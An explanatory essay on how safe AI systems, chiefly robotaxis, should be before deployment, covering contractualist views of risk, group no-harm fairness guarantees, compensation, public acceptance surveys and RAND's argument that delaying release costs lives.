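When an activity is almost certain to harm somebody, ex post contractualists do not discount complaints by each person's probability of being harmed. T. M. Scanlon, who developed modern contractualism, originally took this position. Endörfer (2025) explains the reasoning in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so many small complaints never add up to a large one. Nobody can reasonably reject a principle that burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. If somebody will foreseeably suffer a severe harm, that person's complaint has its full weight, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

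Endörfer applies this to parts that fall from aircraft. Ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of being hit over a lifetime, so about ten will be severely injured. One of them is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. No passenger would lose as much by giving up flying as Jeb did, so ex post contractualism forbids air travel. The ex ante version permits it, because a one in a million chance of losing an arm is a smaller burden than never being able to fly.

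Forbidding air travel seems far too strict. Elizabeth Ashford, whom Endörfer quotes, objects that people would have to give up any activity that carries even a remote risk for someone who doesn't benefit from it. Morgan-Knapp points out that this could include driving to a café. Scanlon has since moved away from the ex post view, crediting Frick's work.

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) doubts that any version of contractualism can handle risk. Almost everything people do might harm somebody, so a society must decide how much risk to some is acceptable for the benefit of others. According to Fried, it can decide this only by making the trade-offs between people that contractualists reject.

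The ex post view also gives the case-by-case bar less support than it seems to. If nobody deploys the example system, 38 people will suffer failures it would have prevented, and each will have as strong a complaint as any of the eight. Scanlon holds that numbers can break a tie when the strongest complaints on both sides are equal. Other philosophers dispute the argument for this, but Rüger finds the conclusion highly plausible. On that basis, an ex post contractualist would reject a system that caused eight deaths to save a million people ten minutes each, but could accept one that caused eight deaths and prevented 38. The same reasoning would allow the rise in group B's risk, because the strength of a complaint depends on how badly the victim fares, not on the victim's group.

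### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

A defender of the case-by-case bar could reply that the complaints are not equal, because deploying the system causes eight new harms, while refusing it only fails to prevent 38 old ones. Most people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save several others, and the German commission also rejected sacrificing one person for others, even in an emergency.

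Deploying an AI system is different from killing one person to save others. That killing uses the person as a means of saving the others, whereas the harm to the eight people newly harmed is a side effect of deployment, and the system would do even better without it.

It is also often unclear which option causes harm. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian causes an injury, but so does a human driver who hits one, so a regulator who licenses both is choosing between two sets of caused harms. An AI system that misses a tumour fails to prevent harm from the disease, as does a doctor who misses it. The distinction between causing and allowing harm matters more when a system introduces a new danger, such as a delivery robot on a pavement that had no vehicles.

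The German vaccination comparison is more useful here than Frick's. The children who die after receiving Frick's second vaccine die of the virus because the vaccine doesn't protect them, but a real vaccine can injure someone who might never have caught the disease. If compulsory vaccination is fair to that person, a lower risk for everyone can justify some harms that the policy itself causes.

If causing harm is worse than allowing it, new harms deserve extra weight, but the example system is still better overall until each new harm counts 4.75 times as much as an old one. Only unlimited weight on new harms would justify the case-by-case bar, and few people who think causing harm is worse would give them that much.

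### What the case-by-case bar protects

The case-by-case bar treats the present distribution of harm as an entitlement. It protects the eight because people happen to handle their cases well, but under it the 50 whom people fail have no claim to anything better.

If the AI system had come first, replacing it with people would spare the eight but newly harm the 38, so the bar would forbid that too. It would preserve whichever system was already in use, even though the human system harms 50 people and the AI system harms 20. Existing expectations deserve some protection, since a family may have chosen its home because the street was quiet. But that is a better argument for giving notice and making changes gradually than for accepting 30 extra failures indefinitely.

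The bar also lets anyone who would end up worse off veto a change. Judging people's risks beforehand doesn't remove this problem if nobody's prospects may get worse. The Amish, for example, gain nothing from air travel but bear some of its risk, so they could still block it. Morgan-Knapp discusses a proposal by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to judge whole social practices, such as transport, instead of each risk separately.

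Software updates show the appeal of judging a series of changes together. Suppose ten groups of road users each suffer 20 injuries a year, and a company makes ten updates. Each update prevents one injury a year in nine of the groups and adds two in the tenth, which is a different group each time. A rule that no update may make any group worse off would block all ten, even though together they would reduce every group's injuries from 20 to 13 a year. But if the same group were harmed every time, its injuries would double to 40 a year, so the series as a whole would still need a limit on the harm to each group.

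Morgan-Knapp finds it hard to say where a practice begins and ends, and notes that modern transport, even taken as a whole, probably makes the Amish worse off. A veto also harms people, including those who die while a regulator waits for a system that harms nobody new. They are easy to overlook because no one can identify them, though the eight can't be identified beforehand either.

### Guarantees that no group loses

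A system fails the group-by-group bar if it leaves any defined group, rather than any individual, worse off. The bar's effect therefore depends on who defines the groups and how. Machine-learning researchers have turned the idea into testable guarantees, usually by comparing a system with a simpler model.

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, train separate models for different groups and set two conditions. Each group's model must be at least as accurate for that group as a single model that ignores group membership, and at least as accurate as any other group's model. If *R*g is the error rate for group *g*, *h*g its own model, *h*0 the shared model and *h*k the model for any other group:

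*R*g(*h*g) ≤ *R*g(*h*0)  and  *R*g(*h*g) ≤ *R*g(*h*k)

In one of their illustrations, the same features predict opposite outcomes in two groups of nearly equal size. A shared model fits the slightly larger group, so its error rate is 33% for that group and about 67% for the smaller one. Forcing the model to be equally accurate for both groups makes the error rate 50% for each. Using a separate model for each group lowers both error rates to 33%.

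Giving a model more information about people's groups can make it less accurate for some of those groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, added age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea. Training error fell from 20.4% to 19.4% overall, but rose in two of the six groups.

| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
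|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

An evaluator who divided these patients only by sex would find that error fell for both groups, from 28.2% to 27.0% for women and from 14.8% to 14.2% for men. Dividing them only by age would also show a gain for every group. The losses appear only when the patients are divided by both age and sex.

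Suriyakumar and colleagues tested a standard type of model on six clinical datasets, and in four of them at least one group did significantly worse once the model used group information. In one dataset, a change that removed a loss for older men created one for older women.

A simpler remedy is to keep the old method for any group that the new one would make worse off. In the worked example, people could continue to handle group B's cases while the AI system handled group A's. That would result in 11 failures in group A and five in group B, or 16 in total, compared with 20 if the system handled everything. This works only if somebody can recognise a group B case in advance and hand it to a person. A hospital could do that with scans from a particular machine, but a robotaxi can't hand over to a human driver each time a cyclist appears.

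Ustun and colleagues apply their guarantee to the finest groups that the recorded traits define, so that nobody can hide a loss by merging groups. Finer groups contain fewer people, though, and proving a gain half as large takes about four times as many cases in each group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) builds on this approach but lets an algorithm form the groups. Both guarantees cover a group's average, so individual members can still lose.

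*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) picks the model whose smallest relative improvement for any group is as large as possible. If the existing model is among the options, the chosen one can't leave any group worse off, because keeping the existing model would give every group an improvement of zero. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's best possible result lacks this protection, and can harm a group that has little to gain. But such a guarantee shares a weakness with the case-by-case bar, because it protects whatever each group has now, including an unfair advantage.

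Protecting every group from loss is different from making groups equal. The example system fails in 1.2% of group A's cases and 9% of group B's. A company could close the gap by making the system fail in 9% of group A's cases too. That change would help no one in group B, and the system would then fail 90 times in 1,000, far more often than people do.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They imagine a screening system that misses future lung cancers more often in Black patients than in white patients. After doing all they can for Black patients, the engineers relabel some high-risk white patients as low-risk, only to make the two groups' miss rates match.

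Levelling down happens because a rule that requires equal rates doesn't specify how high those rates should be. Changing the predictions a model is least sure of only slightly reduces overall accuracy, so the most accurate way to equalise two groups is often to improve results for one and worsen them for the other. This pattern isn't visible in reports that give only the gap between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues found it when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and they recommend setting a minimum level of performance for each group instead of requiring equal rates.

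Equalising rates can hurt the group it is meant to help. In a medical example from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), giving a drug to equal shares of two groups means treating more people who are likely to suffer side effects and fewer who would benefit.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, therefore also require that no group's error exceed its error under an ordinary model. On seven image datasets, most specialised fairness methods did not significantly outperform a carefully tuned ordinary model. Training on altered copies of the images often improved both fairness and accuracy, so helping one group need not make another worse off.

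The group-by-group bar rules out making groups more equal by leaving any of them worse off than under the comparator, but it doesn't prevent new inequality. A system that cut group A's failure rate to 1.2% and left group B's at 5% would pass.

### Compensating the losers

Compensation could make the exchange fairer by giving some of the gains to the people made worse off. Nobody can identify the eight newly harmed people in the example, but the company could pay everyone its system harms, whether or not it was at fault. If each failure costs the victim £10,000, compensating all 20 victims would cost £200,000, or £200 per case. The 30 avoided failures would have cost £300,000, which is more than the compensation.

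It matters whether people are compensated before or after the harm. Endörfer compares giving $500,000 to each person hit by aircraft debris with giving $0.50 in advance to everyone under the flight paths. If each person's risk of being hit is one in a million, the two payments have the same expected value. An ex ante contractualist who assumes that people are neutral about risk has no reason to prefer compensating those who are hit, and would rather give everyone $1 in advance. Endörfer considers it callous to tell Jeb, after he is hit, that he has already had his money. In the worked example, the equivalent advance payment to each member of group B would be £900 (9% of £10,000), which would leave anyone the system then harmed £9,100 short of full compensation.

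Defenders of the ex ante view could answer that everyone has a duty to help Jeb anyway. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only emergency care, the treatment of Jeb is still callous. If it covers Jeb's whole loss, an ex post contractualist could permit air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. Full compensation after the event therefore makes the ex post view much less restrictive, at least for harms that money can repair.

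Morgan-Knapp suggests several ways to ensure that nobody expects to lose from a risky activity. Regulators could require a company to add safeguards or fund services for the people at risk. They could also make the company liable for harm even when it was not negligent. Because a company might go bankrupt before paying its victims, it could pay into a compensation fund in advance, in proportion to the risk it creates.

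None of this can compensate someone who dies instantly, so any benefit to that person has to come beforehand. Morgan-Knapp acknowledges that paying in advance creates another problem. A given sum is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so offsetting a risk costs less in a poor neighbourhood. Companies would have a reason to put the most dangerous services there, unless regulators also limited how far any group's risk could rise.

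## Do people trust a system that is safer only on average?

A deployment can be fair to the people it harms and still fail because the public won't accept it. Passengers can refuse to ride, and voters can press a regulator to withdraw a permit. Researchers have tried to measure how safe a machine must be before people accept it. Most of these studies are about self-driving cars, and most participants want the cars to be more than slightly safer than the average driver.

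### How much safer people want machines to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. About half judged the risks of human-driven cars, and the rest judged those of self-driving cars. Each participant rated a series of yearly death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". From these ratings, the researchers inferred that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for the same share of people to accept them.

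Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The table shows how many times safer self-driving cars had to be for each kind of harm.

| | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The Korean survey replicated the finding about deaths, though with the same lead researcher and nearly the same questionnaire. Neither sample was representative.

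These ratios compare the risk people say they would tolerate from machines with the risk they say they would tolerate from human drivers. Real human drivers are much more dangerous than that. Half of the Korean participants accepted a yearly death rate of about 1 in 100,000 for human-driven cars, but the real Korean rate was over eight times as high. For self-driving cars, half accepted about 1 in 450,000, which is nearly 40 times lower than the real rate. Waymo's reported record, one injury crash for every 5.6 that average drivers would have had, is better than the injury ratios in the table require. No robotaxi fleet has driven far enough to demonstrate a fortyfold fall in deaths.

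In a follow-up experiment, Korean students imagined taking a taxi that drove as safely as the average driver. Their willingness to ride averaged about 6 out of 10 with a human driver and 4.6 with a self-driving system. Another group imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe, and their average was 5.6. That was not significantly different from the score for the human driver, but it doesn't prove that people were equally willing to ride with either. The researchers didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, which might have scored nearly as well.

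Liu and colleagues found that in both China and South Korea, lower trust in the self-driving taxi, not greater fear of it, statistically explained why people were less willing to accept its risks. Fear did help explain why the Korean students were less willing to ride in it. People also feared the self-driving taxi more than the human driver, even though the taxi was safer.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, proposed that people also compare a self-driving car with themselves as drivers. In a survey of 1,745 Americans, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted a self-driving car to be safer.

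Most drivers can be safer than average because a few drivers have many crashes. Suppose 90 drivers have one crash each over some period and another ten have 11 each. The average is two, so 90% of the drivers are safer than average. A car 10% safer than average would have 1.8 crashes, so switching to it would raise the risk for each of the 90 by 80%. They would have good reason to refuse, even though the car would be much safer for the other ten.

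But most drivers can't be safer than the median driver. When Shariff and colleagues asked another 896 Americans to rank themselves, the median respondent still claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

If inflated self-ratings cause the high demands, correcting them should lower the demands. The researchers tested this with 1,925 people online by telling half of them about the bias. That group's average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not change significantly. Self-ratings therefore predict what people demand of machines but may not cause it.

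Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, independently confirmed that drivers tend to rate themselves above average. Most also wanted self-driving cars to be allowed on public roads only if the cars were safer than they believed themselves to be. This is a stronger demand than refusing to ride in one, because it would limit other people's choices too.

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the first American survey, only 11% of people said they would ride in a self-driving car 10% safer than the average driver. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many participants misread the percentages as ranks, taking "10% safer" to mean safer than only 10% of drivers.

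Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a British survey of 1,000 people in December 2024, which used words instead of percentages to describe how safe a self-driving car was compared with a careful and competent driver. If the car was slightly less safe than that driver, 3.7% would use it. The share rose to 36.8% if the car was equally safe, 56.5% if it was slightly safer and about three-quarters if it was much safer.

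General polls are less favourable. In Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026), a survey of 2,050 British adults, 71% preferred a taxi with a human driver and 8% a driverless one. In August 2025, YouGov found a similar split among Americans, 78% to 9%, when asked to assume equal cost and convenience. These polls don't measure how much extra safety would change people's preferences.

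### How people react to a machine's mistakes

People can lose confidence in a machine even when it outperforms a human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants staked their rewards on forecasts by either an algorithm or a person. Some participants first watched the algorithm, the person or both make forecasts. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

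This reaction is partly reasonable when many machines share the same software, since one mistake may reveal a fault in all of them. But the overall record is also evidence, and the participants who had seen the algorithm perform better were ignoring some of it.

The effect appeared repeatedly in that team's experiments. In a related finding, all three studies by Shariff and colleagues showed that people generally demanded more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver, without having seen either make a mistake. There were exceptions, such as one survey in which 19 people would ride in a self-driving car from the bottom percentile for safety, but only one would ride with a human driver that bad.

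People also react strongly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm.

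For every 10,000 people vaccinated, that choice leaves 100 more unprotected and spares one person an injury from the vaccine. If more than one of those 100 would have caught an equally harmful disease, the choice increases total harm. The participants behaved much like defenders of the case-by-case bar, who give extra weight to harm that a new system causes.

Studies of blame have produced conflicting results, which *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) attributes to differences in what the studies compare. Awad and colleagues studied cars in which a human and an automated system shared the driving, and found that participants blamed the human more when both made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues found that automated drivers were blamed more than human drivers in every situation they tested.

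When a driverless robotaxi crashes, there is no human driver to share the blame. According to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), an earlier study found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an automated vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. A regulator may therefore expect criticism for each person a new system harms and little credit for those it spares, since nobody can identify them. That gives the regulator a reason to apply the case-by-case bar even if the law doesn't require it.

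### What the British workshops found

Surveys record quick answers, often from people who have thought little about the subject. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops that gave people more time and information. Researchers held one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of three places: Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle. The 84 participants questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed examples of driving.

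Participants described good driving mainly through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space and staying calm. They did not think arriving without a crash was enough if the driver had broken rules on the way. They seldom thought of casualty statistics unprompted, but found them useful once shown them. The figures mostly reinforced what people already believed. Those who thought most drivers were careful found the number of casualties low for the amount of driving, while those who didn't found it high.

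When the researchers presented road incidents, participants rarely accepted any excuse and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incident. In the notation used earlier, this sets *h* to zero in every case, so every failure by the machine counts as a new harm. All 20 of the AI system's failures in the worked example would then look like reasons to reject it, including the 12 in cases where people would also have failed. One non-driver from Leicester did want to give automated cars the "certain level of leniency" that people give human drivers.

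Before the workshops, 38% of respondents considered the careful and competent driver a reasonable benchmark, and afterwards 73% did. Many had first taken the phrase to mean an average driver, a standard most of them rejected, and accepted it only when they understood that it meant a better one. The researchers acknowledge that they may have encouraged support by showing participants a graph that placed this driver at the top of the scale. There were too few participants for the percentages to represent the country, but the change shows how far an explanation can move people's answers.

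Participants also cared who supplied the evidence. When asked which kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world crash and casualty data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They distrusted information from manufacturers, which have a commercial interest in deployment. Nobody suggested that companies should set the standard. One driver from Leicester expected companies to put all their effort into the early service and let it decline once people were hooked.

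### When people distribute the risk themselves

A German experiment suggests that people don't object to trading one person's risk against another's, even though they demand very safe machines. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed 1,807 people a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and let them move it left or right. The closer the car was to either road user, the more likely it was to hit them, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a crash.

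On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. Suppose there are five people in the car on the left, one in the car on the right and one in the self-driving car. With invented probabilities, the choice looks like this:

| Per million trips | Middle position | Further right |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with the car on the left | 1 | 0.5 |
| Crashes with the car on the right | 1 | 2 |
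| All crashes | 2 | 2.5 |
| Deaths | 8 | 7 |

Moving right prevents one death per million trips but doubles the risk to the person driving alone. The move would pass an aggregate bar that counted deaths but fail one that counted crashes. It would also fail a group-by-group bar that treated people driving alone as a group, if it were compared with the middle position.

Participants made similar choices when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although moving away from the middle raised their own risk. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but moved closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the other car rose. The shifts were modest, and nobody was in real danger. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, a later study of almost 11,000 people in eight countries, Krügel and Uhl (2025) found strikingly similar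 preferences. The vast majority of participants in every country did not simply minimise the chance of a crash.

People may therefore accept a trade-off between road users when they can see what it achieves. The participants knew the odds and chose the car's position themselves, whereas the public does neither when a company announces that its fleet is safer on average.

### The trust problem with each bar

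Under an aggregate bar, people have to tolerate some failures that no careful person would commit, such as leaving a robotaxi on a teenager's foot for eight minutes. Such a failure raises the worry that the system lacks an ability every competent driver has, and a lower crash total doesn't resolve that worry. People who judge driving by behaviour, as the workshop participants did, will treat the failure as evidence about all the driving they haven't seen.

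The public also has to rely on figures that come mostly from the company. Cruise's handling of its 2023 crash shows that suspicion is sometimes justified.

One advantage of the aggregate claim for trust is that a single crash can't disprove it. A company that promises 20 failures instead of 50 has told people to expect failures, but if it promises that nobody will be worse off, the first clear exception breaks the promise. If a system newly harms eight people in every 1,000 cases, it has about a 45% chance of getting through 100 cases without an exception and under a 2% chance of getting through 500. Even at one new harm per 10 million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would break the promise about every two and a half weeks.

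Outsiders would also find a case-by-case promise harder to check, because it rests on simulations like the one Waymo used for the Santa Monica crash. The workshop participants would probably have rejected Waymo's claim that a human would have hit the girl harder, since they assumed that a careful driver would have avoided such collisions.

Shariff and colleagues question whether companies should emphasise safety at all. Advocates have often promised that self-driving cars will cut deaths by 90% or more. That figure comes from the share of fatal crashes attributed to human error, and it assumes that automation would prevent all of those crashes and cause no new kinds of death. A fatal crash after such a promise can feel like a betrayal, as a fire started by a smoke alarm would.

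Many people want to know whether a system is safe for someone like them, and a group-by-group bar comes closer to addressing that. It may matter most to people outside the vehicle, who don't choose to use it, though *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did. But a company's data often couldn't support a promise of no extra risk to any group. If later figures showed that wheelchair users had fared worse, the promise would look dishonest even if the company had believed it.

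### Should public demands set the bar?

The democratic argument for letting public demands set the bar is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how large it may be. Statistics can estimate a fleet's risk but can't determine how much risk is acceptable, which Liu, Wang and Vincent call a political matter. Their practical argument is that if regulators admit cars only slightly safer than human drivers, crashes will still be common, and a public that judges those crashes harshly may turn against the technology.

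In an earlier version of their German paper, Krügel and Uhl (2022) discuss Hansson's suggestion that imposing a risk may be acceptable when a consensus supports it. They propose that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could serve as a kind of consensus. But of the 4,104 people who started their own study, only 1,807 answered both questions about the set-up correctly, and the researchers excluded the rest. A rule based on the remaining answers would leave out more than half of the people it was supposed to represent.

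The main counterargument is that people's stated demands are a poor guide to what they would accept if they knew the facts. In the British survey, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people are killed or seriously injured on the roads. Their average guess was 11,402 a year, while the official figure for 2023 was 29,711. A technology that halved the true figure would still leave about 14,900 casualties a year, more than the average respondent thought there were already. Someone who made that mistake could reject the technology as too dangerous because they believed the existing roads were safer than they are.

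The demands also change with the question and with what people have just learned, so a regulator would have to decide whose answers to use. Before the discussion, the workshop participants' views would have supported the British benchmark much less than they did afterwards. The Korean participants' answers, applied consistently, would rule out human driving as well. Liu, Wang and Vincent do not intend their thresholds for immediate use in regulation, and they warn that requiring cars to be four or five times as safe could lead to many deaths.

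Using public demands only to improve the explanation treats every objection as a misunderstanding, but some are sound. The workshop participants could see without knowing the casualty figures that a manufacturer shouldn't certify its own cars, and that a car should follow the rules even when breaking them would hurt nobody. Regulators can adopt requirements like these without deciding how many times safer than a human driver a car must be. A fixed fivefold requirement, by contrast, would exclude a system that halved deaths, even if it behaved well and independent inspectors had confirmed its record.

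## What is lost by waiting, and can a narrower deployment avoid it?

If regulators wait for a car five times as safe as human drivers, people will die in crashes that a car twice as safe would have prevented. The British government gave a similar reason for not setting its standard above that of a careful and competent driver. In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, Brad Templeton estimates that a single day's delay will lead to 30 to 80 future American deaths. He concludes that people who ask for caution should have to justify it, just as people who take risks do.

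### The RAND model

The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND. They compared letting consumers buy automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates yearly deaths with and without automated cars. The user must supply the inputs, which are how much driving would grow without automated cars, changes in the safety of ordinary cars, the timing and extent of adoption, the effect on demand for travel, the automated cars' safety at first and over time, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded.

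Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. In the short term, releasing autonomous vehicles when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of those futures. In the long term, it saved more lives in all of them, often by more than half a million. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) puts the advantage at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

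RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures. In one, cars 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American driving after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. They reach 80% of driving sooner, after 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said that this had no influence on the report.

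A simpler calculation gives a similar ratio and shows where the difference comes from. Let *D* be the yearly road deaths without automated cars, *s* the automated share of driving, and *e* the fraction of deaths per mile that the automated cars prevent:

lives saved = sum over all years of *D* × *s* × *e*

The table holds *D* at 40,000 and increases *s* and *e* linearly. The first two rows use RAND's dates and percentages, and the other two change an assumption.

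| Release | Years to reach 80% of driving | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035 | 40 | 840,000 |
| 2040, 90% safer | 30 | 430,000 |
| 2035, 90% safer | 30 | 580,000 |
| 2020, 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035, with a public backlash | 80 | 440,000 |

In the first row, the cars save only about 57,000 of the 840,000 lives before 2035. Most of the advantage of early release comes from starting the slow process of adoption sooner. In the third row, developers could make cars 90% safer by 2035 without selling any, and waiting still leads to 260,000 more deaths. In the last row, a backlash doubles the time adoption takes, and early release loses nearly all of its advantage.

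Templeton's estimate for one day also depends on how the delay affects adoption. If a day's delay at the start pushes all later adoption back by a day, the loss is one day's benefit at full adoption, or about 79 lives in this calculation. The loss is far smaller if a pause doesn't affect later growth. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so at its reported crash rates, replacing them with human drivers for one day would lead to about 0.12 extra serious crashes.

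### What has happened since 2017

Consumers could not buy such a car in 2020. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) notes that companies have so far deployed automated vehicles only in fleets. The leading fleet provides over 400,000 trips a week, and Waymo served ten American cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026). Waymo still does less than 0.01% of American driving.

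Safety has improved faster than RAND's early-release scenario assumed, at least on the city streets where Waymo operates. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes, which already exceeds RAND's 75% threshold. However, RAND's thresholds were for deaths, and Waymo has too little data on those.

This record weakens RAND's assumption that improvement depends on wide use. Kalra and Groves expected large safety gains to be difficult before deployment, because cars learn from the miles they drive. But Waymo achieved large gains with a small fleet. Its cars have driven less in their whole history than Americans drive in an hour, and in a study of their first 25.3 million miles, insurance claims were already about 90% lower than for human drivers.

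Developers can simulate hazards they have thought of, but driving on public roads also reveals hazards they have missed. Waymo's problems with school buses and freeway construction zones emerged while its cars were in service. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that 13 incidents in closed construction zones led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles in 2026.

Kalra also warned that a backlash against a crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and suggested a threshold between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The 2023 Cruise crash helped end that company but didn't stop Waymo, whose total driverless miles grew from about 50 million at the end of 2024 to 271 million by June 2026. Nobody can know how fast robotaxis would have spread without the crash.

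A newer forecast combines federal injury data for 2009 to 2023 with results from Waymo's robotaxis, Armaan Malhotra of the University of Toronto tells Howe in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*. The research team assumed that automated cars would cause 80% fewer injuries, or 50% fewer in a more cautious version. In the best case, the cars would prevent over a million injuries in ten years.

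That case requires that by 2035 automated cars account for 10% of the distance travelled, according to Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*. Waymo's driving would have to grow more than a thousandfold to reach that share by itself. Malhotra says that this rollout would take a "monumental effort" and that much of the data comes from big cities. The forecast estimates the benefit of adoption but doesn't compare early release with waiting for a safer car.

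### Objections to the argument from delay

RAND's comparison leaves out other ways to save the same lives. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object that advocates draw attention away from alternatives by presenting driverless cars as the only solution to road deaths. Streetsblog's *the false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) rejects the choice between accepting some robotaxi deaths and accepting the current number of road deaths, and notes that the good results come from limited, near-perfect conditions. Kalra and Groves do let users vary the safety of ordinary cars. If better roads and automatic braking cut yearly deaths from 40,000 to 30,000, every figure in the table above would fall by a quarter, and early release would still save more lives than waiting, but by a smaller margin.

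It is also very hard to tell when a car has become 10% safer than human drivers, though much easier to tell when it is 80% safer. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles. To have a 90% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that a car 10% safer is better, a company would need to drive about 270 million miles, roughly Waymo's total to date. Doing the same for deaths would take about 65 billion miles. A regulator therefore couldn't apply RAND's most permissive policy before release unless it trusted simulations.

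The people saved are also not always the people put at risk. Suppose the cars released in 2020 had been 10% more dangerous than human drivers, but had still become 90% safer by 2035. By the same simple calculation, they would have caused about 30 extra deaths in the first 18 months, but releasing them would have saved about 23,000 more lives by 2070 than waiting a year for cars that were 10% safer. If we count future lives, the argument from delay can therefore justify a system that fails even the aggregate bar at launch. In *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, Templeton poses a similar choice between 100 deaths during testing and a million lives saved by deployment, where the people who die in testing can't be among the million.

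RAND's 10% threshold avoids this problem for total deaths, but deaths could still rise in one group, such as pedestrians. Later improvements would not help the pedestrians killed in the meantime.

Schneier quotes someone who co-wrote a book on driverless cars and finds it odd that road tests continue after deaths that would surely have halted a drug trial. But deaths alone don't halt a drug trial, since patients in a heart trial may die whichever treatment they receive. The people monitoring the trial compare the two groups and stop it if one is doing clearly worse. Robotaxi companies could adopt that practice without waiting for their cars to be perfect.

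Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, accepts part of the argument from delay and sees no reason to hold a vehicle back for further improvement once it meets all the safety constraints described earlier. Developers can try to meet such constraints sooner by deploying a system only where it already does well.

### Restricting where a system operates

An automated vehicle's operational design domain can exclude conditions in which it does worse than a human. Suppose human drivers injure three people per million miles in dry weather and four in heavy rain, while an automated fleet injures one in dry weather and six in heavy rain. Over 90 million miles in dry weather and 10 million in heavy rain, humans would injure 310 people and the fleet 150. If the fleet drove only in dry weather and humans drove the rest, the total would fall to 130, and driving would be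 no more dangerous in either condition than with human drivers alone.

The restriction helps in this example because human drivers take over the rainy trips. If the fleet's cheap fares had already driven taxis out of business, some passengers might walk along dark, wet roads instead. The company would still need to check the risk to pedestrians and cyclists separately within the dry miles.

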